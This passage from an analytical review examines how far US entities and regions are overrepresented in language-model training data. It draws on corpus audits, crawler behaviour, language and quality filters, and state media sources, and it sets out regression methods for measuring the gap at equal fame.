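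Even the paper's own comparison supports its conclusion only some of the time. Across all entities, the smaller model's pairwise judgments matched mentions slightly less well than page views did, and only the larger model's matched them better. Within the most-mentioned and least-mentioned groups, both models' judgments matched mentions better than page views did. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the gap between the two groups. It suggests that the models' judgments reflect something that mentions also reflect and page views miss. That might be exposure itself or real fame, which page views measure imperfectly.

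To explain which of two countries a model picked as larger, Chan and colleagues put the ratio of the countries' mentions and the ratio of their true areas into the same regression. They then removed each ratio in turn and checked how much worse the regression predicted the model's choices. A similar regression with both mentions and page views could help to separate their effects.

A stronger test is to compare models trained on different corpora. Nik Khah compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family of open models, on 747 sentences from six novels. Some of the sentences were much more common in OLMo 2's corpus than in Pythia's. A sentence's fame is the same for both models, so a difference between them is more likely to come from exposure. The model trained on more copies of a sentence tended to predict it better, but the effect was tiny, with a rank correlation of −0.08 for models with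 about 7 billion parameters. Sentences with more than about a thousand copies tended to be famous lines that were common in both corpora, so the comparison could not separate exposure from fame for them.

World-famous entities probably have the same problem. A Kenyan minister who appears far more often in one corpus than in another would be a better test, though models may not learn about ministers the way they learn lines from *Moby Dick*.

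### Measuring the gap at equal visibility

Mozafari and colleagues do not break down their results by country, so their study cannot show whether foreign entities are underrepresented. A breakdown of the correlations wouldn't show it either. If every foreign entity had exactly half as many mentions as an American one with the same page views, mentions and page views could still correlate perfectly within each group. A regression can measure the gap directly:

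log(1 + mentions) = type effect + b·log(1 + views) + g·US + error

The logarithms are natural, and adding 1 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The type effect allows cities, for example, to have more mentions per view than films. The number b describes how quickly mentions rise with views. If b is 1, an entity with twice the views has about twice the mentions.

US is 1 for American entities and 0 for all others, so exp(g) is roughly the ratio of an American entity's mentions to those of a foreign entity of the same type with the same views. The approximation is poor for entities with few mentions, where the added 1 matters.

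Suppose, with invented numbers, that the type effect for cities is −2, b is 0.9 and g is 0.7. For a foreign city with a million views, log(1 + views) is about 13.8. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 2 gives about 10.4, which corresponds to about 34,000 mentions. For an American city with the same views, 0.7 is added to the 10.4.

| City (invented figures) | Page views | Predicted mentions |
|---|---|---|
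| Foreign, less famous | 100,000 | 4,300 |
| Foreign, more famous | 1,000,000 | 34,000 |
| American | 1,000,000 | 68,500 |

The American city has 16 times as many mentions as the less famous foreign one. Most of that gap reflects fame, since ten times the views leads to 7.9 times the mentions (10 to the power of 0.9). The remaining factor of 2 (exp(0.7)) is the advantage of being American.

This number is similar to a comparison of representation ratios, but the two can differ because the representation ratio adds up all mentions and all views, so a few world-famous entities can dominate it. The regression weights every entity equally, so it better describes the typical town or novelist.

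The 2,000 entities in the Mozafari study are unsuitable for the regression because the researchers chose them by their number of mentions, which is what the regression is meant to explain. A better sample would take American and foreign entities from each band of page views, without regard to mentions.

The sample also needs enough Americans. The United States accounts for 9.5% of the citizenship statements in Wikidata, so 400 people drawn at random in that proportion would include about 38 Americans. If actual mentions typically differ from the prediction by a factor of 4.5, the 95% confidence interval for exp(g) would run from the estimate divided by about 1.65 to the estimate multiplied by about 1.65. For an estimate of 2, that is 1.2 to 3.3. With 1,000 Americans and 1,000 others, the 1.65 would fall to about 1.14.

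### What could bias the estimate

A larger sample doesn't correct systematic counting errors. If the alias list caught all American mentions but only half of foreign ones, exp(g) would be about 2 even if the corpus represented both groups equally well. The whole effect in the invented example could therefore come from missed spellings. False matches for foreign places would lower the estimate.

The gap would look too small here too if page views undercounted the fame of foreign entities. If they counted only half of it, the true factor in the example would be about 3.8 instead of 2.

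Random errors in page views can also distort the estimate by making b too small. Suppose b is really 0.9 but is estimated as 0.7, and the American entities in the sample have ten times as many views on average. The regression then attributes too little of the American lead to fame and overstates exp(g) by a factor of about 1.6. Including a second measure of fame, such as a survey, would reduce this error.

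Assigning entities to countries introduces another error. Only 38% of people in Wikidata have a citizenship statement, according to *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*. Treating everyone else as foreign would put many Americans in the wrong group and pull exp(g) towards 1. Leaving them out could also bias the sample, because people with incomplete entries are probably more obscure.

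The types may also be too broad. If most of the Americans in a sample play baseball and most of the non-Americans play soccer, g partly measures how much people write about each sport. Estimating separate effects for each sport's athletes, for politicians and for musicians would make the comparison fairer.

Finally, g combines the effects of nationality and language. In an English corpus, British and Australian entities may have as many mentions per view as American ones, while Brazilian and Vietnamese ones have far fewer. Adding a term for other English-speaking countries would show how much of the American advantage comes from English, and separate terms for each region would keep a small gap in western Europe from masking a much larger one in Africa.

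## How large is the imbalance between the US and other countries?

In every audit that reports an American share of the data, that share is well above the US share of world population, about 4%. The gap is much smaller, and sometimes reverses, when the data is compared with the size of each country's economy. None of the audits compares how often something is mentioned with how well known it is, and they count different things, including country names, web servers and places in image captions.

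### Country names in the OLMo 2 corpus

The most direct count in text comes from Chan and colleagues, who searched the OLMo 2 corpus for the names of 215 countries and territories. The most-mentioned country has 8,600 times as many mentions as the least-mentioned one, and the country at the 95th percentile has 470 times as many as the one at the 5th. The Gini coefficient is 0.772, where 0 means all countries have equally many mentions and 1 means a single country has them all.

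But the gap in population between countries is larger than the gap in mentions between the top and bottom of the list. India has more than 100,000 times as many people as Tuvalu. Even the least-mentioned country has a fair amount of text. China has 441 million mentions, so a top-to-bottom ratio of 8,600 implies at least 50,000 for that country.

Shortages of text are probably more serious for people than for countries. In the roughly one billion tokens that Chan and colleagues sampled for their own training runs, each country appeared between 26 and 165,998 times, while each person on their list appeared between 0 and 9,598 times.

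A count of country names probably also understates how much of the text is American. An American newspaper can report on Toledo, Ohio, without printing "United States", while a foreign news story about a Peruvian town will usually mention Peru.

Chan and colleagues found that small models use a shortcut, picking the country mentioned more often as the larger one. This works fairly well because countries with more mentions tend to be larger (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales). The researchers also tested saved versions of the largest OLMo 2 model, which has 32 billion parameters, on nine kinds of comparison, such as which of two people was born later. They asked for both the larger and the smaller value in each comparison, for 18 tasks in total.

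After 9 billion tokens of training, the number of mentions was the strongest predictor of the model's choices in 15 of the 18 tasks. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more-mentioned name is usually wrong. By 5 trillion tokens, the model got 84.5% of the country-size comparisons right, so a large model can mostly overcome its reliance on mentions for countries. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions never learned to compare areas reliably.

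### Where the web pages are hosted

Earlier audits looked at server locations instead of names. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) looked up the server locations of 175,000 randomly chosen pages from C4, a filtered English version of Common Crawl, and found that 51.3% were in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the US, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. That is about 27 pages hosted in Nigeria, compared with nearly 90,000 in the US.

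Taken literally, these figures mean the US has more than 1,000 times as many pages per English speaker as Nigeria. But Dodge and colleagues warn that many websites use servers abroad, so a Lagos newspaper that rents space in a Virginia data centre counts as American. A page's subject also can't be inferred from its server's location.

Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, got a similar result for 100,000 pages from each of five corpora. Most pages were on servers in the US, and most of the rest were on servers in other English-speaking countries. They did not find this surprising, because the corpora's developers had mainly collected English text.

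In *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, Dunn and Adams (2020) compared the amount of web text from each country with its population. They identified each site's country by the country code at the end of its web address, such as .ng for Nigeria. This avoids the hosting problem but misses Nigerian sites that end in .com. The correlation with population was 0.49 for web text and 0.60 for tweets, so population accounts for about a quarter of the variation in web text between countries.

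### Entities in research datasets

Faisal and colleagues counted entities by country in research datasets, which are far smaller than a pretraining corpus. In Natural Questions, a dataset built from Google searches, 80% of the entities were linked to countries where English is widely spoken. The share was between 53% and 63% in three datasets built from Wikipedia.

Among English-speaking countries, India ranked third in Natural Questions, whose questions come from search queries, but seventh in SQuAD, one of the Wikipedia-based datasets. Searches partly reflect what people want to know about, so Wikipedia-based data may cover India less than public interest would justify. This evidence is weak because the datasets also differ in size and purpose.

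A country's GDP explained 51% to 56% of the variation in how many entities it had, compared with 27% to 40% for population. Adding distance from the places where people speak the dataset's language raised the GDP figure only slightly, to 55%–58%.

In Nwatu and colleagues' catalogue of research datasets, the United States, Britain and India account for about half of the country representation in English records. France, Switzerland and Canada account for about 63% in French records, although Africa has more French speakers than Europe.

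### Places in image captions

Collections of captioned web images are also training data, though for models that generate or interpret images. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, chose 20 common things, such as houses, flags and beaches, and took up to a million English captions about each from three collections. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to find any place in a caption and match it to a country, with the help of a database of place names. On 5,000 captions hand-labelled by the researchers, 91% of the countries the model identified were correct, and it identified 93% of the countries it should have.

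More than half of the captions named no place. Of the rest, 48% referred to the United States, Britain or Canada. The table shows the results by continent for Re-LAION, a cleaned version of the collection used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The shares of world population and GDP are rough current figures, and each ratio is a continent's share of captions divided by its share of population or GDP.

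| Continent | Captions | Population | GDP | Ratio to population | Ratio to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8% | 7.5% | 31% | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Europe | 30.8% | 9% | 25% | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Oceania | 4.4% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| Asia | 16.7% | 59% | 36% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Africa | 3.7% | 19% | 2.5% | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| South America | 1.6% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Europe and Oceania are represented much more like North America than like the rest of the non-US world. Asia and South America have too few captions relative to both population and GDP. Africa has a fifth of the captions that would be proportionate to its population but one and a half times what would be proportionate to its GDP, so whether it counts as underrepresented depends on the baseline.

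The continental figures are averages, and the shares vary widely by subject. North America had 68.8% of the captions about valleys but 22.0% of those about houses. Europe had 60.8% of the captions about houses, and Asia had the largest share for jewellery. Gaps between individual countries can be much larger than those between continents. The researchers found 30,818 American kitchens and 144 Moroccan ones, which is about 24 times as many per inhabitant in the US as in Morocco.

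The geographic distribution was different for captions in other languages. South America's share was 1.6% in English captions and 26.4% in Spanish ones. Europe still had the largest share in Spanish, at 40.9%, even though most Spanish speakers live in the Americas.

The number of images is also an imperfect guide to how much a model could learn about a country. Re-LAION had 715 images of Norwegian roads and 274 of Mexican ones, but the Norwegian images were mostly scenery and the Mexican ones were more varied.

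### Captions compared with real-world quantities

Of these audits, Basu and colleagues' comes closest to measuring representation, because they compared each country's share of the captions about a subject with its real-world share of that subject. They could find real-world figures for only eight of the 20 subjects. They called a country underrepresented if its share of captions was less than two-thirds of its real-world share, and overrepresented if it was at least 1.5 times that share.

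| Subject | Real-world baseline | Countries underrepresented | Countries overrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | Number of households | 47.5% | 14.5% |
| Car | Motor vehicles per person | 47.1% | 21.1% |
| Hotel | UN tourism statistics | 37.3% | 21.0% |
| Road | Length of road network | 23.9% | 38.0% |
| Beach | Length of coastline | 39.1% | 36.9% |
| Mountain | Average elevation | 56.2% | 14.1% |
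| Island | Number of islands | 4.9% | 42.9% |
| Jewellery | Jewellery exports | 14.1% | 70.8% |
| Average | | 33.8% | 32.4% |

On average, about a third of countries had too few captions, a third had too many and a third were close to their real-world share. The United States was consistently overrepresented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti often had too few captions. A second collection, DataComp1B, gave similar averages of 31.6% and 35.1%.

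The 33.8% is a share of countries, so Haiti counts as much as India. It does not measure how many people live in the underrepresented countries or how large the shortfall is. For small countries, it may also reflect chance, since a country that should have three captions but has one counts as underrepresented.

Some of the baselines are doubtful too. The baseline for mountains is average elevation, which ignores a country's size, so tiny Andorra is expected to have more than twice as many mountain captions as the United States. The baseline for cars has the same flaw if the researchers used vehicles per person without multiplying by population. A few countries have much of the world's islands, including Sweden with more than 200,000, mostly uninhabited, so almost every other country has a small expected share that is easy to exceed. The percentages for single subjects therefore depend heavily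 on the choice of baseline. The baseline for houses is probably the soundest, and by that baseline nearly half of countries had too few captions.

### The American share and the Icelandic anomaly

In October 2026, *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* searched the captions in five image collections for a fixed list of country names, nationalities, capitals and selected other cities. The United States came first in four collections, with between 13.55% and 21.18% of the captions assigned to a country. That is three to five times its share of world population but less than its share of world GDP (about 26%).

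The true American share is probably higher. The list includes New York but apparently no US states, so "a barn in Texas" would match nothing. In DataComp1B, the US share was 13.55% using the list, while Basu and colleagues, whose method recognised states, found a North American share of 33.6%. Their figure includes Canada and Mexico and covers only 20 subjects, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

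In the fifth collection, CC12M, Iceland came first with 10.24%, just ahead of the United States with 9.99%. The word list is a simpler explanation than repeated content. It includes German country names, such as "Island" for Iceland, and the search ignores capital letters, so a caption about any tropical island may have counted as a mention of Iceland.

Country names also carried more weight than city names, so "Ellis Island, New York" could have been counted as Iceland. The United States and Britain came first when Basu and colleagues analysed captions from CC12M with a context-aware method. The same error would affect the other four collections, though not enough to put Iceland first.

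The audit also found that the American share of Wikipedia image captions fell from 20.0% in English to 8.5% in equal samples of French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The ten largest economies still accounted for 53.5% of the captions in those four languages, but three of the four are the main languages of countries in that top ten.

Both caption audits found that a country's number of captions correlated strongly with its GDP (rank correlations of about 0.8) and much more weakly with its population.

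### American English

The spelling and vocabulary of a corpus are indirect evidence of who wrote it. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted how often 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms, such as "center" and "centre", appeared in six pretraining corpora. The American spelling's share ranged from 73% in Wikipedia to 87% in a collection of books. For pairs of different words with the same meaning, the American share was 61% to 75%.

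They also built a broader measure that covers grammar and common phrases. It splits a text into strings of two to five words and compares how often each string occurs in American and British books. In a test, it correctly identified the variety of English in 93% of 1,500 news passages. By this measure, the American share ranged from 72% to 80% across the six corpora.

These figures concern language and not entities, and the broader measure even discards any string that contains a named entity.

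An even split between American and British forms is also the wrong baseline. The United States has roughly two-thirds of the world's native English speakers, so by that measure a 72% to 80% share for American forms is only slightly more than proportionate. But it has only about a fifth of all English speakers, and many of the others, including most Indians and Nigerians, learn a variety closer to British English. Relative to all English speakers, American English has three or four times its proportionate share.

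Post-training data are also skewed toward the US. Nayeem and Rafiei found 28.9 million matching forms in 21 public post-training datasets, and 76% of the forms were American.

### Predicting tweets from 130 countries

Many developers do not disclose where their training text comes from. Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) tried to infer it from the models' behaviour in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*. They collected English tweets from the areas around 927 airports in 130 countries. To keep the topics similar, they built each sample from 250 tweets, one for each of 250 common words such as "money" and "school".

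They then measured each sample's perplexity, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the words people wrote. They tested two families of models, Facebook's OPT and the multilingual BLOOM. The table shows average perplexity for the largest model tested in each family, in standard deviations from the mean of all samples. Negative numbers mean better predictions than average.

| Country | OPT | BLOOM |
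|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Pakistan | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 |

Both model families predicted American and British tweets best, and tweets from South and Southeast Asia worst. Although the two families were trained on different text, their results correlated at nearly 0.9, excluding the smallest BLOOM model. Neither a country's population nor its GDP per person predicted how well the models did. This is consistent with the caption audits, which found a strong link with total GDP but only a weak one with GDP per person.

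Dunn and colleagues suggest that the geography of the training data may be a cause, but they had no direct information about it. A poor score for Manila could reflect how people there write on Twitter rather than a lack of text about the Philippines, because their tweets may mix English with Tagalog and OPT was trained only on English text.

The results also fit poorly with the audit of web servers. C4 had more than 100 times as many pages from Indian servers as from Nigerian ones, yet both models predicted Nigerian tweets much better than Indian ones. The models trained on web text similar to C4, though not on C4 itself. At least one of the two methods must be a poor guide to whose writing models learn from, and server location seems more likely to be the poor guide.

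### People and institutions at equal fame

None of these audits counts people or institutions by nationality in a pretraining corpus and compares the counts with how well known they are. The size of the American advantage among equally well-known people and institutions is therefore unknown, as is the shortfall for any other region.

Comparisons with population probably overstate the American advantage, because American films, companies and universities are well known abroad, while few people outside Indonesia can name an Indonesian university. If fame tracks GDP more closely than population, the caption audits suggest that the American advantage is modest, perhaps well under a factor of two, though South America and much of Asia would still have only about half the text that their fame warrants. These audits are weak evidence about scientists and hospitals, however, because the captions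 describe things like beaches and kitchens.

A regression of mentions on page views could measure these gaps directly in an open corpus such as Olmo 3's.

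## Why does training text mention non-US entities less?

A hospital in Hanoi can be as well known as one in Denver but appear in much less training text. Most of the shortfall probably arises because people write fewer English web pages about the Hanoi hospital and developers of English-only corpora discard the Vietnamese ones. Crawlers and quality filters also treat regions unequally, but the measured differences are mostly small.

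For a page about a hospital outside the US to reach a model, someone has to write it and put it on the open web. A crawler has to find it, and the site has to allow crawling. The page then has to pass a language filter and usually a quality filter, and the developer decides how heavily to weight its source. Post-training can add a separate imbalance.

### Text that nobody puts on the open web

Common Crawl doesn't log in to websites, so it misses whatever a clinic posts only in a private Facebook group. It also misses radio and television unless someone publishes a transcript. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected web articles by state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They name India as a country that their dataset underrepresents or omits, because its state media is mainly radio and television.

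Even in English, the amount of web text differs greatly between countries. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) gathered 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl and inferred the owners' locations from their descriptions of themselves. They labelled 3.0 million sites as American and about 30,000 as Nigerian. Per English speaker, the US had roughly 40 times as many sites as Nigeria, a much smaller gap than the factor of more than 1,000 suggested by server locations. These websites had passed only Common Crawl's selection and a loose test for English, so a large gap already exists before the stricter filters run.

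### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl can't copy the whole web, so it has to choose which sites to visit and how many pages to take from each. It relies mainly on harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate a site from the rest of the web:

harmonic centrality of a site = sum, over all other sites, of 1 ÷ (links on the shortest path from that site)

A site that links directly to a hospital adds 1 to the hospital's score, and a site four links away adds a quarter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million sites connect to each hospital through some chain of links. If those sites are typically three links from the Denver hospital and four from the Hanoi hospital, the scores are about 333,000 and 250,000. One link from a well-connected site can shorten most of these paths, which probably helps institutions that large English-language sites write about.

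Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, simulated different ways of choosing among pages that Common Crawl had already fetched. When limited to 10% of the pages, visiting sites in order of centrality (how well connected they are by links) reached 223 top-level domains (web address endings such as .vn and .org), compared with 422 for a random order. Many of these endings belong to countries, so a small crawl ordered by centrality probably covers fewer countries than a random one.

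Centrality was also a poor predictor of text quality. Compared with a random order, collecting pages in order of centrality yielded 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages, depending on the automatic quality classifier used. A perfect ordering would have yielded 4 to 8 times as many.

Common Crawl's actual choices of pages were no better matched to quality. Across 5.7 million sites in an early-2024 crawl, the share of a site's pages that Common Crawl copied was almost unrelated to how many of them passed a quality filter (correlation −0.08). Ostendorff, who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, estimates that the crawl left out 58 million high-quality pages whose addresses Common Crawl already had. The estimate assumes that a site's missing pages are as good as the ones Common Crawl fetched.

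A disproportionate share of these missing pages came from national and regional news publishers and scholarly repositories. Sites ending in .uk made up only 6.1% of the sites but had 23% of the missing pages. Some of the missing text is therefore the kind of local reporting that would mention a regional hospital. The estimate is of little use for Vietnamese text, however, because the quality filter was built for English.

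Ostendorff suggests fetching three pages from each site, scoring them with classifiers, and crawling deeper into the sites that score well. In simulations, this found up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as crawling every site to the same depth. Ostendorff acknowledges that it could also reduce coverage of languages and regions that the classifiers score badly.

### The crawl compared with what people visit

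Common Crawl's selection of pages does not seem to distort the mix of languages much. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compared a billion-token sample of a 2025 crawl with the million websites that Google Chrome users visit most. About half of those sites were mainly in English, and the next most common languages were Japanese (6.2%) and Spanish (6.0%). The crawl had a similar mix of languages and topics, but with more German and less adult content.

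This comparison is a weak test of national balance. Chrome has few users in China, so Chrome data cannot show whether the crawl covers Chinese sites fairly. A crawl with too many American pages and too few Nigerian ones would still pass the test, because both are in English.

### Sites that block crawlers

A site's owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore the file, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite studies showing that the ones run by Common Crawl, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta follow it. In September 2025, 9.5% of the million sites blocked Common Crawl completely and 10.6% blocked OpenAI's training crawler. About a quarter of the thousand most popular sites blocked OpenAI's crawler.

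News sites block crawlers more often than most other sites do. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 news outlets and found that 34% blocked OpenAI's crawler, including 55% of those rated highly for factual reporting. They did not report figures by country, so it isn't clear whether blocking widens the gap in coverage between the US and other countries. If American newspapers block crawlers more often than Kenyan ones, for example, blocking would narrow the gap between those two countries.

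The effect also depends on the developer. Le Monde and Bild allow OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals but block other crawlers, so OpenAI may have more recent French and German news than a developer that relies on Common Crawl.

### Text in other languages

FineWeb, a widely used English corpus, leaves out pages that a language filter doesn't rate as likely enough to be English. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb's developers extract the text of each page and drop sites on a blocklist of adult content. A program called fastText then scores how likely the text is to be English, from 0 to 1, and the developers keep documents that score at least 0.65. They also remove near-duplicates and apply rules against repetitive or badly formed text.

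*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% of Common Crawl's documents are classified as English, and describes a multilingual corpus built from the other 60%. An English-only corpus excludes that 60%, which includes most of the local coverage of many countries.

Li and colleagues took the 118 million articles in the state media dataset from both FineWeb and FineWeb2, so the dataset gives a rough idea of how much each country loses in an English-only corpus. The last column shows the share of each country's state media pages that such a corpus would keep.

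| Country | Pages in English | Pages in other languages | English share |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 3.75 million | 21,300 | 99% |
| Singapore | 4.61 million | 386,000 | 92% |
| Qatar | 3.58 million | 803,000 | 82% |
| Vietnam | 1.68 million | 1.22 million | 58% |
| Turkey | 2.30 million | 3.42 million | 40% |
| Germany | 1.02 million | 2.49 million | 29% |
| Poland | 109,000 | 2.34 million | 4% |
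| Sweden | 51,800 | 1.65 million | 3% |
| Norway | 2,091 | 692,000 | 0.3% |

Qatar has 33 times as many English pages as Poland, although Poland has more than ten times as many people. The true English shares are probably lower than those in the table, because FineWeb can contain a copy of the same article from every crawl, while FineWeb2 removes copies across crawls.

Adding other languages helps only where enough text exists. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but in 70% of them more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. A model could learn little from such a collection about local institutions such as hospitals.

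The confidence threshold also matters more in some languages than in others. Penedo and colleagues set it one standard deviation below each language's median score, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. For Swahili, a threshold of about 0.3 gave the best results and still removed almost 65% of the documents that the software had labelled as Swahili. Many of those were probably in another language, but an earlier multilingual corpus used a threshold of 0.7 for every language, which would have removed even more.

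### English pages that fail the English test

English pages can also fail the language filter, and *AboutMe* found that this happens more often to pages from Asia. For that study, Lucy and colleagues searched 24 Common Crawl releases from 2020 to 2023 for pages with addresses such as "about-me" or "about-us", and paired each with a random page from the same site. Software found the place names on each "about" page and matched them to a database, using context to distinguish, for example, Alexandria in Virginia from Alexandria in Egypt.

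The researchers assigned each site to the country it mentioned most. This gave a location for 63% of the sites, compared with about 10% for a method based on country codes in web addresses. In a hand-checked sample, the assigned country was correct for about 79% of the sites with a location.

They then ran ten filters on the paired pages:

- Four programs that identify languages: fastText, CLD2, CLD3 and langdetect.
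- Four classifiers that score how closely a page resembles a collection of supposedly good text. The collections were Wikipedia, pages that Wikipedia cites, pages that Reddit users link to, and a mixture of Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books.
- A small language model trained on Wikipedia, which scores how predictable the page's wording is.
- The rules that DeepMind used for its Gopher model, which remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or lacking in common English words such as "the" and "of".

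The Gopher rules removed 31% of pages from eastern Asia, 30% from southern Asia, and 29% from both south-eastern Asia and northern Africa. They removed 26% of pages from North America and from northern and western Europe.

For most of the other filters, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring tenth of pages. Several gave low scores to pages from Asia. The largest reported difference was for CLD2, which was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from eastern Asia as one from northern Europe. But CLD2 removed just 5.2% of all pages, so the removal rates for these two regions probably differ by only a few percentage points.

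The sites' topics explain part of the gap. About 29% of the eastern Asian sites were about equipment and production, a topic that generally scored poorly. But Asian pages still had the lowest language scores after the researchers controlled for topic and length.

Lucy and colleagues examined the paragraphs that the software had labelled as non-English. Some came from pages that did mix languages, for example by including a translation. Others were in English but contained names of products, people or places from outside the English-speaking world, which the software misclassified as another language. These mistakes may reduce mentions of foreign entities more than the overall removal rates suggest, because pages with the most foreign names are the most likely to be removed.

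### Do quality filters favour American pages?

Lucy and colleagues also used regressions to separate the effects of location from those of topic, length and whether the page's owner was a person or an organisation. The table uses their results to compare an American page with an otherwise similar Asian one, combining the effects of continent and of being in one of the five main English-speaking countries. Differences are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean that the American page scores higher.

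| Filter | American page's advantage over an Asian one |
|---|---|
| CLD3 (language) | +0.22 |
| CLD2 (language) | +0.22 |
| fastText (language) | +0.19 |
| langdetect (language) | +0.10 |
| Predictable to a model trained on Wikipedia | +0.15 |
| Resembles pages that Reddit users link to | +0.04 |
| Resembles pages that Wikipedia cites | −0.03 |
| Resembles a mixture of Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | −0.06 |
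| Resembles Wikipedia | −0.16 |

All four language programs favoured the American page, but three of the four quality classifiers slightly favoured the Asian one. Topic affected scores much more than location did. For example, the classifier based on Reddit links scored news sites almost 0.8 standard deviations above art galleries. A country's scores also had no clear relationship to its GDP. Quality classifiers of this kind therefore probably explain little of the American advantage.

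### Filters in current pipelines

Developers still use filters like these. FineWeb combines fastText with Gopher-style rules, and *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes quality classifiers as central to many prominent datasets and to models such as Meta's Llama 3. In October 2026, Ostendorff called fastText classifiers trained on English reference text the prevailing choice. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) reports that the developers of an Indian model applied quality classifiers to both English and Indian-language text.

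However, many newer classifiers select for educational value and can be much stricter. FineWeb-Edu keeps only 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. *AboutMe* did not test this kind of classifier, so its regional figures may not apply to them. A page listing a hospital's departments and visiting hours probably has little chance of passing, whichever country the hospital is in.

Educational classifiers can also give text a higher score for its style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* found that rewriting a text to sound like Wikipedia could raise its score enough to get it into the training data. That could help entities that already have encyclopaedic articles, and Wikipedia covers Europe and North America more than other regions.

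Classifiers trained on English can give erratic scores to text in other languages. In Ostendorff's sample, the classifier behind DCLM, an English dataset, gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005. A classifier from the chipmaker Nvidia scored English sites higher, at 0.49 compared with 0.37 for non-English sites.

Strict filtering doesn't have to remove local knowledge, though. For *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues translated about 5 million documents from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with two English classifiers. They trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. Models with up to 8 billion parameters trained on the top-scoring 10% of documents in each language did no worse on tests of regional and cultural knowledge.

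Sabolčec and colleagues selected the best documents within each language, so English text could not displace Swahili text. A single cut-off for all languages could be more harmful, because *propella-1* (2026) found that the same pipeline produces text of different measured quality in different languages. The tests also probably measure knowledge of widely known facts and customs more than knowledge of obscure institutions.

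Filters for offensive text may also remove mentions of non-US entities. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four such filters on English sentences from Common Crawl in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. Among the sentences that mentioned Central Americans and were flagged by at least one filter, a list of banned sexual words flagged 99.3%, while two of the other filters flagged only 8.1% and 0.4%. These percentages don't show how much of all text about Central Americans the list removes. A rate so close to 100% might also come from a batch of near-identical spam.

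It is hard to check how much text each country loses because most web documents don't show where they come from. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to use web addresses to assign a region to all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2, but could not do so for 74% of them. In a sample of the most confident labels, only 41% matched the region declared on the page.

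### Weighting and repetition

After filtering, developers decide how much weight to give each source. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) notes that they often add code, academic papers and Wikipedia to the web text. Each addition reduces the share of training data that comes from local news sites and small institutions' own pages.

Pages that are crawled more often can also carry more weight in the training data. FineWeb removes near-duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that Common Crawl fetches in ten crawls can appear ten times. Removing copies across the whole corpus would cut the state media dataset from 118 million articles to 58 million.

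FineWeb2 removes copies across crawls, then repeats some of the remaining documents. Penedo and colleagues grouped documents by how many near-copies each had and measured what share of each group their quality filters removed. They gave the group with the lowest removal rate ten times the normal weight. French documents with no near-copies got no extra weight because the filters had removed a larger share of them than average. A good local page that Common Crawl fetched only once can therefore count a tenth as much as a page it fetched several times.

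### What kind of non-US text survives

State media is well represented in training data because it is usually free to read and governments produce a lot of it. Russia has 8.3 million English pages in the state media dataset, second only to the United States, and Qatar has more than China.

State-controlled media also publish English articles about other countries, so some of what an English corpus contains about a smaller country may come from a larger country's government. Li and colleagues studied English articles from state-controlled media, 215,984 from Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. They grouped facts from the articles into 1,476 topics, and more than 1,100 of these appeared only in the Russian articles. The topics that the Russian outlets covered more heavily included foreign events such as the Libyan civil war.

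Among English state media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last part of this rise began in late 2024, when pages from independent outlets fell several-fold. Li and colleagues attribute the fall to publishers blocking crawlers. They applied 2025 labels to every year. Those labels are the first to count America's international broadcasters as controlled, but labels from 2022 give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

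State media makes up less than 1% of English pages, so its effect on an English corpus is probably limited. It makes up much more in some smaller languages, including 17.8% of pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, and more than half of those state media pages come from controlled outlets. State media also makes up about 7% of pages in Norwegian Nynorsk and Māori, but all of it comes from independent public broadcasters.

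### How modest losses multiply

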